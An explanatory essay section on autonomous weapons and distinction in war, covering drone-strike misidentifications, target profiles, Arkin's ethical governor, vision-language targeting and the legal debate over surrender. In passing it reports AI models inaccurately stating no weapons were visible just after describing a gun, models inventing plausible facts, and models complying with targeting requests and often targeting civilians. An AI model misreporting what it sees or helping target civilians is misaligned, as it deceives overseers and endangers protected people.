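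Specialist image analysts were watching the same video from another location. They described a less threatening scene than the crew did, and they reported children. But they could reach the ground force only through the Predator crew, which did not pass this on. Helicopters fired on the convoy and stopped when the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, typical of Afghan women. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties. The official investigation, by Major General Timothy McHale, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew, among other failures.

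The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. The military had intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. For about eight hours, drones followed one driven by an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi. Analysts saw him stop at what they believed was an ISIS safe house, collect a bag and later load containers into the boot. They inferred that he was carrying explosives. In fact the house belonged to his boss, the bag held a laptop and the containers held water.

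The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that children were outside the frame of the drone's video. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that one child was visible in the footage two minutes before launch, though easy to miss. He said a main cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.

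Watching Ahmadi for longer did not protect him, because his observers interpreted each new observation to fit what they already believed. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a similar case in Raqqa, Syria, in 2016. The US-led coalition observed a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.

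### Could a machine without fear do better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. He makes the case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and has designed software meant to enforce the rules. He argues that machines could improve on soldiers without being perfect, because the standard of human conduct is low. His evidence includes a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

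Arkin argues that a machine feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, even if the enemy then destroys it. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He expects it to avoid scenario fulfilment, of which he gives the *Vincennes* as an example. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula also argues that such weapons can make the use of force more ethical, provided that experienced operators use them.

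The Afghan record supports the point about self-protection. If troops often misidentified civilians because they felt threatened, a machine that didn't need to protect itself could wait, and would avoid some of those errors. The soldiers in Kunar feared for their lives, but an uncrewed post could have held fire while the girls cut grass. The advantage shrinks when the machine is guarding people, because waiting puts them at risk.

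The argument is weaker for errors caused by expectation. The analysts who followed Ahmadi were not under fire. A tip about a white Toyota and a belief about a house misled them, and a machine that received the same tip and the same list of safe houses would start with the same errors. A false report also misled Taylor's officers, who were neither angry nor in combat.

Arkin's critics also reply that human errors vary from person to person, so one person can catch another's. The Uruzgan analysts saw children where the drone crew saw fighters, and the helicopter pilots stopped the attack. In the Gulf, the captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the airliner was not a threat. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that operations with Afghan partners, who knew local behaviour better, tended to cause fewer civilian casualties. A hundred weapons running the same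 software would probably all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, and a human supervisor might trust them too much to intervene.

But in the Gulf and in Uruzgan, the people who read the situation correctly did not change the decision in time. Such a check works only if doubts reach the person who decides. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended that a separate team challenge the strike cell's conclusions.

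Another objection is that a comparison based on casualty files leaves out most of the soldiers' correct decisions, because these rarely lead to an investigation. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a soldier at a checkpoint whose warning flare failed to stop an approaching car. He noticed that the air was hazy, decided he had time for a second flare, and fired it. The driver stopped. In another case, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved for a better angle, saw that the figures were children, and did not fire.

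A fair comparison would also give the human and the machine the same information and the same task. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis only measured an altitude and read a code, while the crew had the harder task of deciding whether the aircraft was hostile. Aegis's correct readings are therefore weak evidence that a machine would have made a better decision than the crew. A high score at recognising rifles in clear photographs would be equally weak evidence of how a machine would have done with the Uruzgan video.

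CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It suggests that if autonomous weapons did better, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires. But soldiers can also make fewer mistakes. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance and training in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, with no apparent harm to the missions. Lewis and Ilachinski also propose software that would warn a crew when someone new enters the target area, or when the crew is no longer following the vehicle it started with. An autonomous weapon would then have to do better than a soldier with those warnings, which is a higher standard than Arkin's.

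## How is a target described to a machine?

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a description called a target profile. Somebody has to write that profile before anyone knows what will match it, whereas a patrol leader ordered to stop the rebels using a valley road can work out on the spot which travellers the order covers. Conventional weapons don't need such a description. An artillery crew, for example, aims at a place and a time, as the campaign group Article 36 points out in a 2019 discussion paper.

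Engineers have four main ways of describing a target to a machine: a fixed signature, a classifier trained on labelled images, a set of explicit rules, and a general model that can read a written instruction. This section compares them using the example of a pickup truck driving along a valley road during a civil war, with four men in the back, all carrying rifles. The truck, the rifles and the road would look the same whether the men were members of a rebel group going to ambush an army post, and so could lawfully be attacked by the army, or villagers going to guard a well against bandits, and so were protected civilians.

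### A profile is a stand-in

Whoever writes a target profile chooses some characteristics of the intended target that a sensor can measure and uses them to represent the target. Article 36 illustrates this with landmines. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. It is intended for enemy soldiers, but it can sense only pressure, so civilians and animals set it off too. An anti-vehicle mine may have the same kind of profile with a threshold of 150 kg, and neither threshold corresponds to anything in the law of war.

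Article 36 concludes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent". Some approximations are much closer than others. A weapon tuned to the sound of individual enemy warships will rarely respond to anything else, but one that detects hot vehicle engines will respond to every car in the area. Narrowing the profile helps, though the weapon may then miss real targets whose readings are slightly unusual.

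A commander cannot judge a target profile by what it is meant to hit. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that detects engine heat and has been tested by its developers only on armoured vehicles. Telling a commander that this weapon targets armoured vehicles would be wrong, because nobody has checked what else sets it off. Civilian cars might, and the commander needs to know that to assess whether an attack would be lawful.

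### Fixed signatures

The oldest method is to store a measurable pattern in the weapon and compare readings with it. Mines use weight, some torpedoes use sound, and the Harpy uses its library of hostile radar signals.

The Harpy's target profile is a good one because, as Sari notes, the radar emission that triggers the attack is also the feature that defines the category of target. A matching signal is therefore direct evidence that a lawful target is there. The profile also accounts for some changes in the target. According to the manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

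The pickup truck has no equivalent of the radar signal. A fixed signature could represent its weight, engine heat or speed, but a farmer's truck would also match all of these. It could not represent the rifles, let alone the difference between rebels and villagers. If the rebels used a particular military radio, its signal would make a better signature, but the weapon would be detecting only the radio, which a villager might have picked up.

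### Learned classifiers

A classifier learns its target profile from examples. People collect images and label each one, for example as "tank" or "truck". Training then adjusts the software until its answers mostly match the labels. Given a new image, the classifier outputs a class and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.94". The score expresses confidence in the label, not the probability that an attack would be lawful.

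Sari's example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike and then matches what its camera sees against them. In standard use, the pilot still assigns a target to each bomb. Sari considers an army instead sending such a weapon to search an area for, say, self-propelled guns. The weapon would then rely on "proxy features", visual patterns that stand in for whatever makes the object a lawful target, and its accuracy would depend on how well those patterns correspond to lawful targets. The patterns can also be hard to inspect. Article 36 warns that an object which triggers a false match may not look like the target to a person, so a commander could struggle to foresee what else the weapon will attack.

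Much therefore depends on who wrote the labels and what they could see. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a small model that looks for surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. An expert in military aerial imagery decided which images contained a military area. The developers trained the model on 101 images that did and 200 randomly chosen "civilian" ones, which showed homes, industry or countryside. Another AI model wrote the captions. This is a sensible way to build a missile-site detector, but "civilian" here means only that no military equipment was apparent from above. A shell factory or a house where troops are sleeping could carry that label.

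A label such as "combatant" has the same weakness and is more dangerous. The person labelling a photograph sees clothing, a weapon and perhaps a posture, and records an impression. The photograph doesn't show whether the man belongs to an armed group or what he did an hour later. Article 36 cites reports that the United States counted "military-age" men killed in drone strikes as combatants. If developers took their labels from records of that kind, the classifier would learn the same assumption.

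A classifier can represent much more about the pickup than a fixed signature can. It could learn to find pickups, people, rifles, and the combination of all three. Developers could name that combination "armed group vehicle", but the name would add no information. The classifier would produce the same output in both versions of the story, very probably with the same confidence score.

### Rules: Arkin's ethical governor

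Explicit rules can include conditions that no picture shows, such as "not near a hospital" or "only if the orders require it". The best-known design is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers. He and his colleagues described a prototype in 2009 and ran it on a simulated drone.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It receives a list of statements about the situation, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It also holds two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come from the orders for the mission. The check then runs as follows:

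1. People must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. Perception software must have identified the target with sufficient certainty. It supplies a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty value, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. The governor tests every active prohibition. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
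4. It then looks for an obligation, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one rule must require the attack. If none does, the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids shooting.
5. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would do the least collateral harm. A table sets how much harm is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. At the lowest level the table permits none, and at the highest it permits even "high" collateral damage. If no combination is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

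In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings and approved the attack, although it might have killed the people in the taxi.

These results show that software can apply rules of this kind consistently once it has the facts. The facts came from elsewhere:

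| What the governor needs | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Whether the target is a combatant, and how certain that is | Perception software, which Arkin assumed would eventually be accurate enough |
| Whether a target has surrendered or is wounded | Also perception, during the attack |
| Where the hospital, the flats and the cemetery are | Maps and other information about the area |
| The kill zones, the obligations and the level of military necessity | Commanders, before the mission |
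| How far each weapon's effects reach, and how much harm is acceptable | Tables, which the developers filled with hypothetical values |

Arkin openly called accurate discrimination a major assumption of the research. This assumption covers most of what soldiers find difficult. In the cemetery scenario, for instance, the simulation presented the mourners as a group of enemy soldiers, but at a real funeral somebody would have to work out which of them were relatives.

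Suppose the governor's rules include an obligation to attack vehicles carrying rebel fighters on the valley road. The governor can also represent the kill zone, a nearby clinic, this week's rules of engagement and an exception for men who surrender, most of which a classifier trained on pictures of pickups cannot. But it depends on other software to determine whether a vehicle is carrying rebel fighters. If that software classifies four villagers as combatants because they have rifles, the governor will approve an attack on them and name the rule that required it. Even a complete set of rules, which may be impossible to write, would not prevent this.

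Article 36 also objects to rules that tell a weapon what to spare. A weapon that holds fire when it recognises an ambulance needs a profile of ambulances, but many different vehicles serve as ambulances, some with markings that are hard to see. Worse, the law presumes that people and objects are civilian in case of doubt, while a list of protected things covers only what is on it. Civilians would in effect have to make themselves recognisable to the machine. The criticism applies only partly to the governor, because step 4 makes holding fire the default, though an error about who the men are can still satisfy the obligation. Article 36 is less worried about simple cases, such as a ship's missile-defence gun that stops when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

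### General models that read instructions

The newest approach uses general models that take in both images and text. A user can describe the target in ordinary words, or ask whether a scene meets a written rule, without training a new classifier. This seems to remove the translation problem, because the instruction and the law are now both expressed in words.

Ordinary words are ambiguous, though. *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (Kim, Karker and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that let soldiers type in a target just before a mission. A soldier who asks for tanks may also get water tanks and propane tanks. In the experiment, six users tried to improve the phrase "a jet plane" so that the software would find fighter jets. When they added details such as "sleek, high-speed military plane" and "highly maneuverable in the air", the average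 detection score fell over three rounds to 0.7%, then 3.4%, then 6.7% below its starting point. Removing unrelated concepts from a list that the software offered raised the score by 13 to 17%. Details that help a person understand a target can therefore make the software worse at finding it. The test used only 75 images and detectors much simpler than today's leading models.

In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used a detector to locate anything that might be a vehicle and a general model to name it. When the model could answer freely, its names often differed from the official labels, so the researchers had to match them up afterwards. They also tried giving the model a list of known types, plus the option "novel" for anything unfamiliar. A weapon would need a similar way to report that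 it cannot identify something. In both versions, the model named only the type of vehicle, and knowing that a vehicle is a pickup does not settle whether an army may attack it.

Wording also matters when the question is about behaviour. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) tested AI agents on clips taken mostly from films, web videos and news. The software marked 715 lines of speech as threats when the definition of "threat" included giving orders, but 129 when the definition was limited to threats of violence. The researchers also told a model to mention weapons only if it saw them. It began ending its descriptions by stating that no weapons were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. Better prompts fixed both, but the researchers found the problems only by checking the results by hand. A commander would have to find such faults before launch.

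Some researchers have put these models in charge of simulated defences. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), models had to use pictures to tell intruding drones from birds and civilian drones. A near-frontier model acting as commander sent a defender after a harmless object in only 2 of the 361 rounds in which it saw one. A cheaper model did worse. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), where the civilian drone was made to look like the hostile one, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a pursuer after it 134 times in 80 games. The near-frontier model's result is impressive, but its task was easier than the pickup in one important respect, because each picture contained the cues the model needed.

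Models have behaved worse with real images of people. In November 2026, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* reported that leading models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. The test mainly measured whether models refuse such requests, so it provides less evidence of how well they could apply a carefully written rule.

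In a California demonstration with live explosives, the company Scout AI (2026) showed its system turning a commander's plain-language objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. As TechSpot describes it, a large model planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller models on the vehicles. The vehicles found an unarmed test truck, and the system cleared a drone to detonate its charge. The demonstration resembles the pickup case, except that nobody had to determine who was in the truck or whether it was a lawful target. It also points to a practical constraint that GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* examines. The most capable models will probably need computing power outside the drone, over links that an enemy can jam, and models small enough to run on board can do less.

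A general model can represent more about the pickup than the other approaches can. It could be instructed to attack only if the men belong to the rebel group or are taking a direct part in hostilities, and to treat them as civilians if in doubt. It could also use an intercepted phone call, or a note that villagers in this valley guard their wells at night. If the rebels stop, stack their rifles and raise their hands, it could apply the surrender exception without having been trained on that exact scene.

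A model still cannot supply facts missing from its inputs. In a scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), an AI assistant watches a divided city and reports movement in plain language, but it cannot be more precise because the scene is too far away for its sensors. That answer is acceptable, but a model may instead fill the gap with something plausible, which *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) calls unacceptable where decisions must follow rules of engagement. That paper's remedy is to have the model look up the relevant passages of written doctrine before it answers. This should reduce mistakes about the rules, but the doctrine contains no information about these four men.

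A weapon that follows a written rule still has a target profile, which is the set of scenes the model classifies as matching the rule. That set depends on the model's training and the rule's exact wording as well as its meaning, so a commander can read the rule in a few seconds and still not know which scenes would trigger the weapon.

### Where, when and what kind

A profile is only part of the instruction. People also decide where the weapon may search, for how long and for what type of target, and these limits change what the profile picks out. "Any moving vehicle" would be a reckless profile for the valley road on market day. It might be adequate for one stretch of the road for one hour, if the army has closed that stretch and scouts have established that only a rebel convoy is on it. The sensor would measure the same thing in both cases, but in the second, people would have distinguished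 the convoy from civilian traffic before the launch.

Existing weapons such as the Harpy work this way. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person to pick and strike its target. For certain landmines, international rules require a marked perimeter, a fence or similar barrier, and soldiers to monitor it. These safeguards make up for a target profile that cannot tell a soldier from a child.

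According to Article 36, the larger the area and the longer the search, the less a commander is likely to know about what the weapon will meet. Each strike is also another chance for the profile to match the wrong thing. Even with limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, somebody still has to find out who uses the road.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. Under those rules, no army could send an autonomous weapon after the pickup, even if the men were rebels.

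People also make less visible choices, including how close a match must be before the weapon attacks and which of several matches it should prefer. The SPICE-250's manufacturer leaves it to the user's policy whether the bomb may switch to another target when it cannot find its assigned one. All of this assumes that the profile does not change after launch. Sari notes that if a weapon adjusted its own profile in flight, the distinction between applying a person's legal decision and making a new one would become less clear. Article 36 suggests prohibiting such weapons, because a commander's judgment before launch would be about a profile that the weapon no longer uses.

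## Why is the judgment so hard to specify?

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that a machine cannot judge who is a legitimate target. They may mean that no machine ever could, that no machine has yet shown that it can, or that the law requires a person to judge however good machines become. Few defend the first claim. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory recognise anything that people can. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) bases the case against such weapons on evidence about what machines can do, not on principle. Still, five arguments recur for why nobody can specify this judgment for a machine, and each has a serious reply.

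### Legal categories are not formulae

The ICRC argues that applying the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective requires an assessment of context and values, so the definitions "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". A target profile is a formula because it consists of measurements and thresholds. The ICRC concludes that a profile cannot replace the legal assessment, which a person has to make.

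Values matter most in the rule of proportionality. An attacker might have to weigh the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers against damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, cites this comparison in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and nonetheless concedes that it is not always possible to convert military gain and civilian harm into the same unit. The rule of distinction involves a smaller value judgment about whether destroying an object would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

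Nobody can write a formula for "military objective", but a weapon doesn't need one if it attacks only a kind of objective that is easy to describe. The Harpy, for example, only has to recognise certain radars. Wood (2026), a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that much targeting in wars between uniformed forces works this way. A tank, fighter jet or bunker is usually a lawful target once an attacker has identified it, although the attacker must still consider harm to civilians nearby. Wood thinks that recognising an enemy soldier is similarly a matter of matching a uniform.

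The reply works well for military equipment, and even the ICRC accepts that the status of such objects depends less on context. It works less well for everything else that armies use. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, Heller cites, among other evidence, a Chinese system that sorts photos of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Recognising muddy uniforms through smoke is much harder. A uniform also doesn't show whether the soldier wearing it is wounded or surrendering.

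### There is no pattern for a civilian

Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has studied AI for decades, wrote her paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. She argues that a recognition system needs a definition it can apply, and that the law does not provide one for civilians. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions leave the definition to common sense. She concludes that nobody can turn the concept of a civilian into a recognition algorithm.

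However, a weapon would not need to recognise civilians if it could recognise lawful targets and held its fire on everyone else. This would also fit the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Wood suggests this approach for wars in which fighters dress like civilians. The autonomous weapon would check whether a person is armed and, if so, whether they are using their weapon in a way that permits an attack, for instance by aiming it at friendly troops. It would spare many people whom the law allows it to attack, since direct participation in hostilities can be hard to detect. Wood's examples are acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to combat units and planting bombs.

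This is a strong reply, because most of the weapon's errors would be false negatives, which lose the attacker a target but do not kill a protected person. Wood expects few protected people to match the pattern, but some would. Civilians defending themselves against looting soldiers keep their protection, but a sensor would register them as armed people aiming at friendly troops. The approach also avoids most of the problem of specifying direct participation, rather than solving it, by having the weapon ignore every form of participation that is hard to see.

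### Sensors do not record intentions

Whether a person is protected may depend on the purpose of an act or on what it will cause. If it depends on the purpose and the weapon's sensors do not reveal it, the weapon can be right only by luck. Human Rights Watch went further in 2012, arguing that soldiers judge people's intentions partly by understanding their emotions, and that this requires having emotions oneself.

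Heller replies that the law mostly concerns outward conduct. Civilians who fire at the enemy, mark targets or deliver ammunition to the front line lose their protection, whatever they are thinking. Even belligerent nexus, the test of direct participation that sounds most like a question about motives, is about the purpose of the act rather than the person's state of mind.

Heller is right that attackers do not have to read minds, but a person's purpose can be an objective fact and still not be visible. The man digging by a road at night looks much the same whether or not he is planting a bomb. If the video doesn't contain the information needed to tell the difference, no machine can work it out from the video, however capable it is. This is the only part of the argument that holds in principle, and it applies equally to a soldier watching the same video. A machine that had an intercepted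 call explaining the digging would be better placed to judge than a soldier without it.

Heller tests the argument on a scenario from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, the task is object recognition, which Heller thinks machines do well. If they look real but the mother shouts "put your toys down", the task is to understand speech, and a machine that knows her language could do better than a foreign soldier. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing informative, Heller concedes that a human would be better at recognising that she is afraid and the children are playing.

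Heller then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this soldier would very probably make a serious mistake, and accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. The accusation is fair, given how often tired and frightened soldiers misjudge people. But even if the soldier might kill the boys, the example does not show that a machine would spare them. In 2023, Heller thought giving a machine common sense would probably take decades. Models that interpret images and speech have improved a great deal since then, so the case he conceded may no longer favour the human so clearly.

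### Nobody can list the circumstances in advance

Suchman's main argument concerns "situational awareness", a military term for understanding one's surroundings, including their politics and culture as well as the enemy's forces. It has three premises:

1. A rule such as "attack only combatants" does not list the situations to which it applies. It relies on soldiers to work that out on the spot.
2. A machine can act only on conditions that its designers have specified unambiguously.
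3. Nobody can know all the conditions of combat in advance.

So designers cannot turn the rule into code that a machine could apply as soldiers do. Suchman argues that vague rules are an advantage for people, because a general instruction can then work in situations its author never imagined. She also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised American plans for a missile defence system in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between checking that software follows its specification and checking that the specification fits the situation. A weapon could pass the first check and still attack the wrong people.

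Even if nobody can write down a rule for this judgment, that does not prove that a machine cannot learn it. A classifier can learn to recognise a truck without anyone defining one, just as people recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. Suchman anticipated this argument and answered that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats, whereas people can take in anything that turns out to matter.

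That answer is out of date, because general models can now apply an instruction to a scene that nobody described to them beforehand. The second premise is no longer true as stated, and neither is Suchman's assessment that AI had made no progress on situational awareness in unpredictable surroundings. Her demand that the weapons' proponents carry the burden of proof is still reasonable, because a model that can respond to a new scene may respond to it incorrectly.

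Training a weapon on labeled examples is also difficult, because whether four men with rifles were fighters may depend on facts that nobody recorded. Military files are a poor substitute for those facts, since a record of who died in a strike may repeat the misidentification that led to the strike.

The second problem is that nobody can read a learned rule the way they can read a written one. The ICRC holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if it is too opaque for users to understand, predict or explain what it will do, and it is especially concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation. Critics can therefore object that written rules are too crude and learned ones too opaque. Wood replies that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a commander needs a weapon predictable enough for the mission. This is sensible, but someone must have measured how the weapon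 behaves in similar conditions.

### The enemy adapts

Even a good rule for separating fighters from everyone else may become less reliable as the enemy comes to understand it. An enemy who learns what triggers a weapon, from a published rule or by watching what the weapon attacks, will try to avoid those triggers or set them off falsely. Suchman points out that this adaptation distinguishes combat from most settings in which automation has succeeded.

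John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, suggested limiting autonomous weapons to targets that could not have surrendered, such as forces that were firing at the time. Sparrow expects enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon came near, which would be entirely lawful, and to start again once it had left. Fighters could evade Wood's test in the same way, by lowering their rifles.

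Heller answers that deception works on people too. Fighters have pretended to surrender or dressed as civilians for centuries, and would have given up these tricks if soldiers could usually detect them. Heller also expects a machine to notice as quickly as a soldier when someone who has put down a gun reaches for it again, and argues, as Arkin does, that the machine could risk waiting longer before firing.

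The argument therefore shows that any rule will need revising, but not that machines cope with deception worse than people do. How fast each can adapt matters more. A patrol that has been tricked once can be more careful the same afternoon, whereas a trick that fools one weapon will fool every copy until somebody updates the software. If the trick only lets the enemy escape, the attacker has lost a target but broken no rule. Protected people are endangered afterwards, when a frustrated attacker loosens the rule so that the weapon fires at more people.

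### The dispute over surrender

These arguments all apply to whether a weapon could recognise surrender. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, assumes that machines will learn to distinguish military from civilian objects in at least some settings, but argues that recognising surrender would still be difficult. The weapon would have to notice that soldiers had dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up, which is harder than noticing that they are soldiers. It would also have to interpret their actions, because signals of surrender differ between countries and types of unit.

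Sparrow says that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising three intentions. Surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and place themselves under enemy control. They intend the enemy to perceive this, and they intend to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Sparrow adds the third intention because surrender works a little like a promise, in that giving the signal sincerely changes the soldier's moral status.

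Heller and Wood reply that this misreads the law. Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering must make that intention clear. A soldier who wants to give up but does nothing to show it remains a target. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol describes the usual signals, such as laying down arms and raising one's hands, or waving a white flag while emerging from shelter. Heller considers identifying this limited set of behaviours to be object recognition, much like identifying a uniform.

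This is largely convincing as a statement of the law, but it does not fully answer Sparrow, who was discussing ethics and left legality to others. It also overstates how settled the signals of surrender are. States disagree about the white flag. The 1987 commentary says that an aircrew can surrender by waggling the wings, while Sparrow writes that there is no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat. Wood notes that visual signals are often useless when aircraft fight beyond visual range, though crews can use open radio channels instead. A programmer would have to decide which signals count as surrender before encoding them.

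The evidence that machines can already recognise surrender is thin. Wood states that they can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and that some existing weapons do so. In the supporting endnote, Wood says only that certain South Korean systems are "claimed" to have long been able to recognise several signs of surrender, and cites two articles from 2015.

The protocol also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat* in the circumstances. According to Wood, whether an attacker should have recognised this depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a wounded enemy, so he must hold his fire in cases where a pilot flying past at high speed could not tell that the enemy was *hors de combat*. By the same reasoning, the standard for an autonomous weapon would depend on its sensors and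 its distance from the fighting.

Taken alone, this would let an army lower its obligations by buying a weapon with worse sensors. Wood replies that a weapon's limitations restrict where an army may use it and do not excuse the result. He adds that every such weapon arguably needs a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, unless the way the army uses it makes this unnecessary, as with single strikes that cannot hit people wounded by an earlier one. Otherwise, using it might breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Wood defends autonomous weapons and the ICRC is one of their main critics, but they nearly agree here, as the ICRC gives a similar warning about using such weapons in swarms.

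Sparrow and Heller also disagree about false surrender. Sparrow argues that a weapon must tell real from feigned surrender, because otherwise enemies would surrender whenever it approached and resume fighting when it left. He thinks it can be legitimate to attack people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. Heller says that soldiers must respect a signal of surrender, whatever they suspect, until the person's actions show that it was false. On Heller's view the weapon's task is easier, because it needs to recognise only the signal and any hostile act that follows.

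But Sparrow raises a practical problem with Heller's solution in a footnote. A machine that cannot take prisoners leaves surrendered soldiers where they are. If no troops arrive to collect them within a reasonable time, Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to take up arms again. Knowing this, an army might distrust every surrender to a machine, which he says would be disastrous. An attacker therefore needs somebody to accept the surrender as well as a way to recognise the signal.

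How reliable the weapon must be depends on what it is compared with. Sparrow describes three possible standards without choosing between them: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Heller says that a weapon needs to comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers do. He cites critics who accept this, but at least one pair of them meant a "competent and conscientious" soldier. Heller's exhausted recruit is evidence about what soldiers actually achieve, and a machine could outperform him and still fall short of what the law expects of a careful soldier. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood also objects to treating reliability as a simple measure.

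Another possibility is to make surrender easier for machines to recognise. In some kinds of warfare it already is. Sparrow notes that tank crews surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, and that submarines surface and fly a white flag. He thinks machines might learn to recognise both. For other forces, he considers a radio beacon that would broadcast an agreed surrender signal. Regular armies could fit beacons to aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, but insurgents are very unlikely to carry them. A beacon would also solve the problem completely only if no other way of surrendering to a machine were valid, in which case a soldier with a broken beacon could still be a target while standing in the open with his hands up.

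Sparrow thinks that if a weapon cannot recognise surrender, the time between launch and strike matters. A torpedo may run for forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, because somebody checked the ship before firing. Sparrow calls this a "tight leash". On a "long leash", an underwater drone might search a wide area for any military vessel, and nobody would check whether the ship it found had surrendered. Sparrow is undecided about such weapons. Launching one may be acceptable if the chance of hitting a surrendered target is low enough, but he still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

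### Does protection depend on the attacker's strength?

Additional Protocol I also protects people who are "in the power of an adverse Party". This usually means prisoners, but according to the 1987 commentary, a defenceless adversary is *hors de combat* even without laying down arms. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) argues from this passage that a soldier's protection can depend on who is attacking.

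Umbrello and Wood imagine a group of Coalition tanks meeting an Iraqi platoon in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered. They have rifles but no visible radio, and no civilians or other Coalition troops are nearby. Umbrello and Wood argue that because the Iraqis can do nothing to harm the tanks, they are out of the fight and the crews should not attack them. If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same Iraqis become lawful targets because they could kill someone. They are at least as badly outmatched as before, so their status depends on whether they can do harm, not on whether they can defend themselves.

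Whether a drone may attack armed fighters in the hills can also depend on its mission. If it is flying alone to another target, they cannot harm it and are arguably protected, but they are not protected if it is covering a team on the ground. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single definition of *hors de combat* would work for all autonomous weapons, or even for one model on every mission. Commanders must therefore be able to change a weapon's targeting rules as the situation changes, for instance when fighting to capture a city gives way to occupying it.

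If this were right, the judgment would be much harder to specify, because the weapon would have to assess its own side's vulnerability as well as the enemy's behaviour. The better armoured the machine, the fewer people it could lawfully attack. But Umbrello and Wood acknowledge that an army may attack a train carrying tanks and their crews far from the front, although the crews may be defenceless and are not yet fighting. They do not directly answer this objection.

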